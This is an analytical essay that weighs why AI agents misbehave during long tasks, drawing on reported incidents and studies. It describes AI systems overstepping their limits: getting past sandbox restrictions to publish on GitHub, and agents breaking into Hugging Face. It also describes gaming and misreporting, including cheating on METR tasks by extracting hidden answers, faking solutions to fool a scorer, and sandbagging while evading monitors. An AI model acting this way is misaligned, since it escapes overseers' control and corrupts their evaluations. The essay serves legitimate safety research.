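The second row is the most useful for detecting terminalization, because only a model that values completion for its own sake should finish work that nobody wants and nobody will score. The last two rows mainly help distinguish pursuit of the score from the other explanations.

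The first two readings can also coincide. A model trained mostly on programming problems with automatic tests may not have learned to distinguish completing a task from passing its tests. It could then exploit a flawed test and still be completing the task by the standard it learned.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring and further training, and then restored limited access.

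In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but the benchmark's rules called for entrants to publish theirs on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that blocked outside access, then published its results on GitHub.

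All three readings predict this. Publication may have looked like the last step of the task or a condition for the entry to count, and the model was also obeying one of two conflicting instructions. The earlier models gave up on publishing only when they failed to find a way out, so they had apparently taken the same instruction as part of the task. The new model may therefore have differed from them more in persistence and skill than in its goal.

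In another case, the model was asked to solve a problem but tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers, and it worked around a security check that blocked it. Pursuit of the score explains this better than an interest in solving the problem, although a model might count any correct answer as completing the task. The model openly told the user what it was doing, so it was probably not trying to deceive them. But if it expected only its answer to affect its score, it had no reason to hide its other actions.

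Forgetting may explain some of these breaches. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. A model that valued completion above its limits should break them even when it remembers them. The improvement suggests that some breaches resembled the trading agents' drift, in which a long record of work outweighed a short instruction. OpenAI gives no rates for the breaches or the improvement, so the share of breaches that forgetting explains is unknown.

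### Exploiting a flawed test

There is better evidence that some models pursue the score. In June, the research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

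METR does not publish the rate of cheating, but the effect on its main measurement shows that it was extensive. That measurement estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
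| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. We would expect this of a model that pursues the score and cheats when honest work looks difficult. A model that valued the real task would have had little use for a hidden answer, except perhaps as a guide to solving the task.

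The result does not yet show that the score is the model's lasting goal. METR believes that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. A model told to maximize its result might reasonably treat a loophole as part of the challenge, although this explanation is weak where the task forbids the strategy. It would help to rerun the same tasks with a statement that only a genuine solution is useful. If the cheating stopped, the model had probably misunderstood what the user wanted. If it continued, overzealous instruction-following would be a much less likely explanation.

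### Agents that studied their scorer

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

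Each agent had to break into an assigned program through one specified flaw, and the instructions stated that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs unintentionally could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were all supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

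METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

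Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents' other behaviour also fits pursuit of the score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for without breaking into the programs. They kept working because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent much of their later effort making a false solution look genuine. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, in which case the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

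The other two readings explain this less well. A false record brings an agent no closer to a real solution, and an agent that was merely eager to follow instructions would have had no reason to disguise how it got its answer. METR also found strong evidence that agents often recognized that they or other agents were acting outside the intended task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

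Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% prior probability that an agent values completion for its own sake, 40% that it pursues the score, and 40% that it follows instructions overzealously. Suppose also that, when given an impossible task, it would focus mainly on the scorer with probability 0.15, 0.6 and 0.15 under these respective explanations. Observing that focus would change the probabilities to about 9%, 73% and 18%. Completion as an end becomes less likely because score pursuit better predicts the observation.

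Repeating the calculation for each of the 97 agents would be a mistake, because they read one another's messages. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An interest in the scorer could have spread from a few agents to hundreds. The classifications are also uncertain, because METR did not inspect them in detail and its analysis relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it was investigating.

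### Sacrifices and useless access

Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which an agent pursuing only its own score shouldn't do. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." But agents also helped others when they expected no benefit to their own task. According to METR, one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Overzealous instruction-following could therefore explain part of the incident.

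The agents' interest in access itself is the closest thing to a terminalized means in this incident, though their reason for it was still instrumental. Two thirds of the sampled agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. But they hoped to find something useful, and exploring widely is sensible when the obvious approaches have failed.

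One agent's response when the access proved useless is more informative. This agent coordinated much of the work and had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that valued access for its own sake should have kept expanding its access. But this is only one agent, and its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so METR could not rule out that it had run out of budget or finished for another reason.

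A reader of an investigator's essay in Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler account, in which the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This account needs no terminalized goal beyond completion, because it treats everything the agents did as a means to it. The agents' focus on appearances suggests that their goal was to pass the test rather than to complete the task.

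The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Training could have reinforced the use of these boards if it helped agents pass, as in the GRPO example, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed independent investigations that would examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

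### Measuring how often models exceed their scope

OpenAI used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user has authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time.

How much the 0% rules out depends on the number of runs, as with the perfect compliance in the shutdown tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports an improvement in more ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the document to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

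According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra still pursued actions outside its scope in a minority of cases, even when the task stated the scope explicitly. These included simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without learning to do so everywhere. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in scenarios like its training ones but did worse in others.

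These rates show how often a model goes beyond what it was asked or allowed to do during a task. All three readings predict that this will sometimes happen, so the rates don't measure terminalization. A fall in the rate could mean that the model cares less about completion, cares more about limits, or expects graders to penalize breaches. OpenAI says it changed its pretraining data as well as its grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause either.

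### One model at several stages of training

If outcome-based training turns means into ends, the effect should grow as that training proceeds. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences. Models also differ in size, data and much else, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

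Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model instead. They ran InstrumentalEval, the benchmark from the earlier study, on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think. This model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on outcomes that were checked automatically. The benchmark has 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed such reasoning.

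| Stage | Answers expressing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Outcome-based training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise happened during preference training, before any outcome-based training. The further rise to step 200 was six tasks out of 76 and may be noise. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200.

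The later decline is more convincing. The final version stopped expressing such reasoning on 13 tasks where the model had expressed it after imitation, and started on three others. If the two versions were equally likely to express it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. There is still some doubt about the decline because Alparslan and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions reasoned at greater length, as models often do after outcome-based training, the limit may have cut off more of their answers before they reached a decision.

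If outcome-based training steadily made models more power-seeking, we would expect the opposite trend. But the benchmark scores what a model writes in response to a scenario, and Alparslan and colleagues state that a positive score does not establish a corresponding internal goal. A model that proposes copying itself to finish an assigned task is treating copying as a means to that end. Measuring whether a model pursues copying for its own sake would require a second version of each scenario in which copying could no longer help with the task. The training also used problems whose answers a program could check, and may have included little that resembled days of unsupervised work.

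To test whether a model comes to value completion for its own sake, researchers could give a half-finished task to copies of the model saved at different points in training. They could then tell each copy that the user has withdrawn the request, that nobody will score the result, and that every further step spends the user's money. A model that values completion itself should sometimes continue anyway. If later copies continued more often than earlier ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of task, the change would be hard to explain as pursuit of the score or eagerness to obey. The researchers would have to check that the model believed them, because a model that suspected a hidden grader might finish the task to earn a high score.

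### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Much of the evidence about the Hugging Face agents' goals comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. There is some reason to trust this evidence. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought. Such training would encourage a model to conceal its intentions there. The Hugging Face agents also wrote freely about deceiving the scorer, even though they expected the scorer to examine their transcripts.

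Even a candid chain of thought shows only part of an agent's motive. An agent that writes about getting past the scorer is evidently trying to do so, but this could be its final goal or a means to another goal. A model can also produce a plausible reason for an action it would have taken anyway out of habit.

This evidence is weaker for newer models. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the monitors. These findings come largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. But OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought.

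The change particularly affects attempts to measure whether models pursue the score. OpenAI tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It counts a case as oversight gaming if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Both measures depend on the model writing down its reasoning, so a lower rate could mean the model thinks less about graders or only that it writes less about them.

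Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model pursuing the score mentions the grader in 80% of runs if it writes openly, but in only 30% if it writes guardedly. A model with some other motive mentions the grader in 5% of runs either way. If the two motives are equally likely beforehand, a mention is strong evidence in both cases, raising the probability that the model is pursuing the score to 94% for the open writer and 86% for the guarded one. A run with no mention lowers that probability to about 17% for the open writer but only to about 42% for the guarded one, so it is much weaker evidence against score pursuit when the model writes guardedly. METR raised the same concern about Sol's successors in June, warning that if they showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection.
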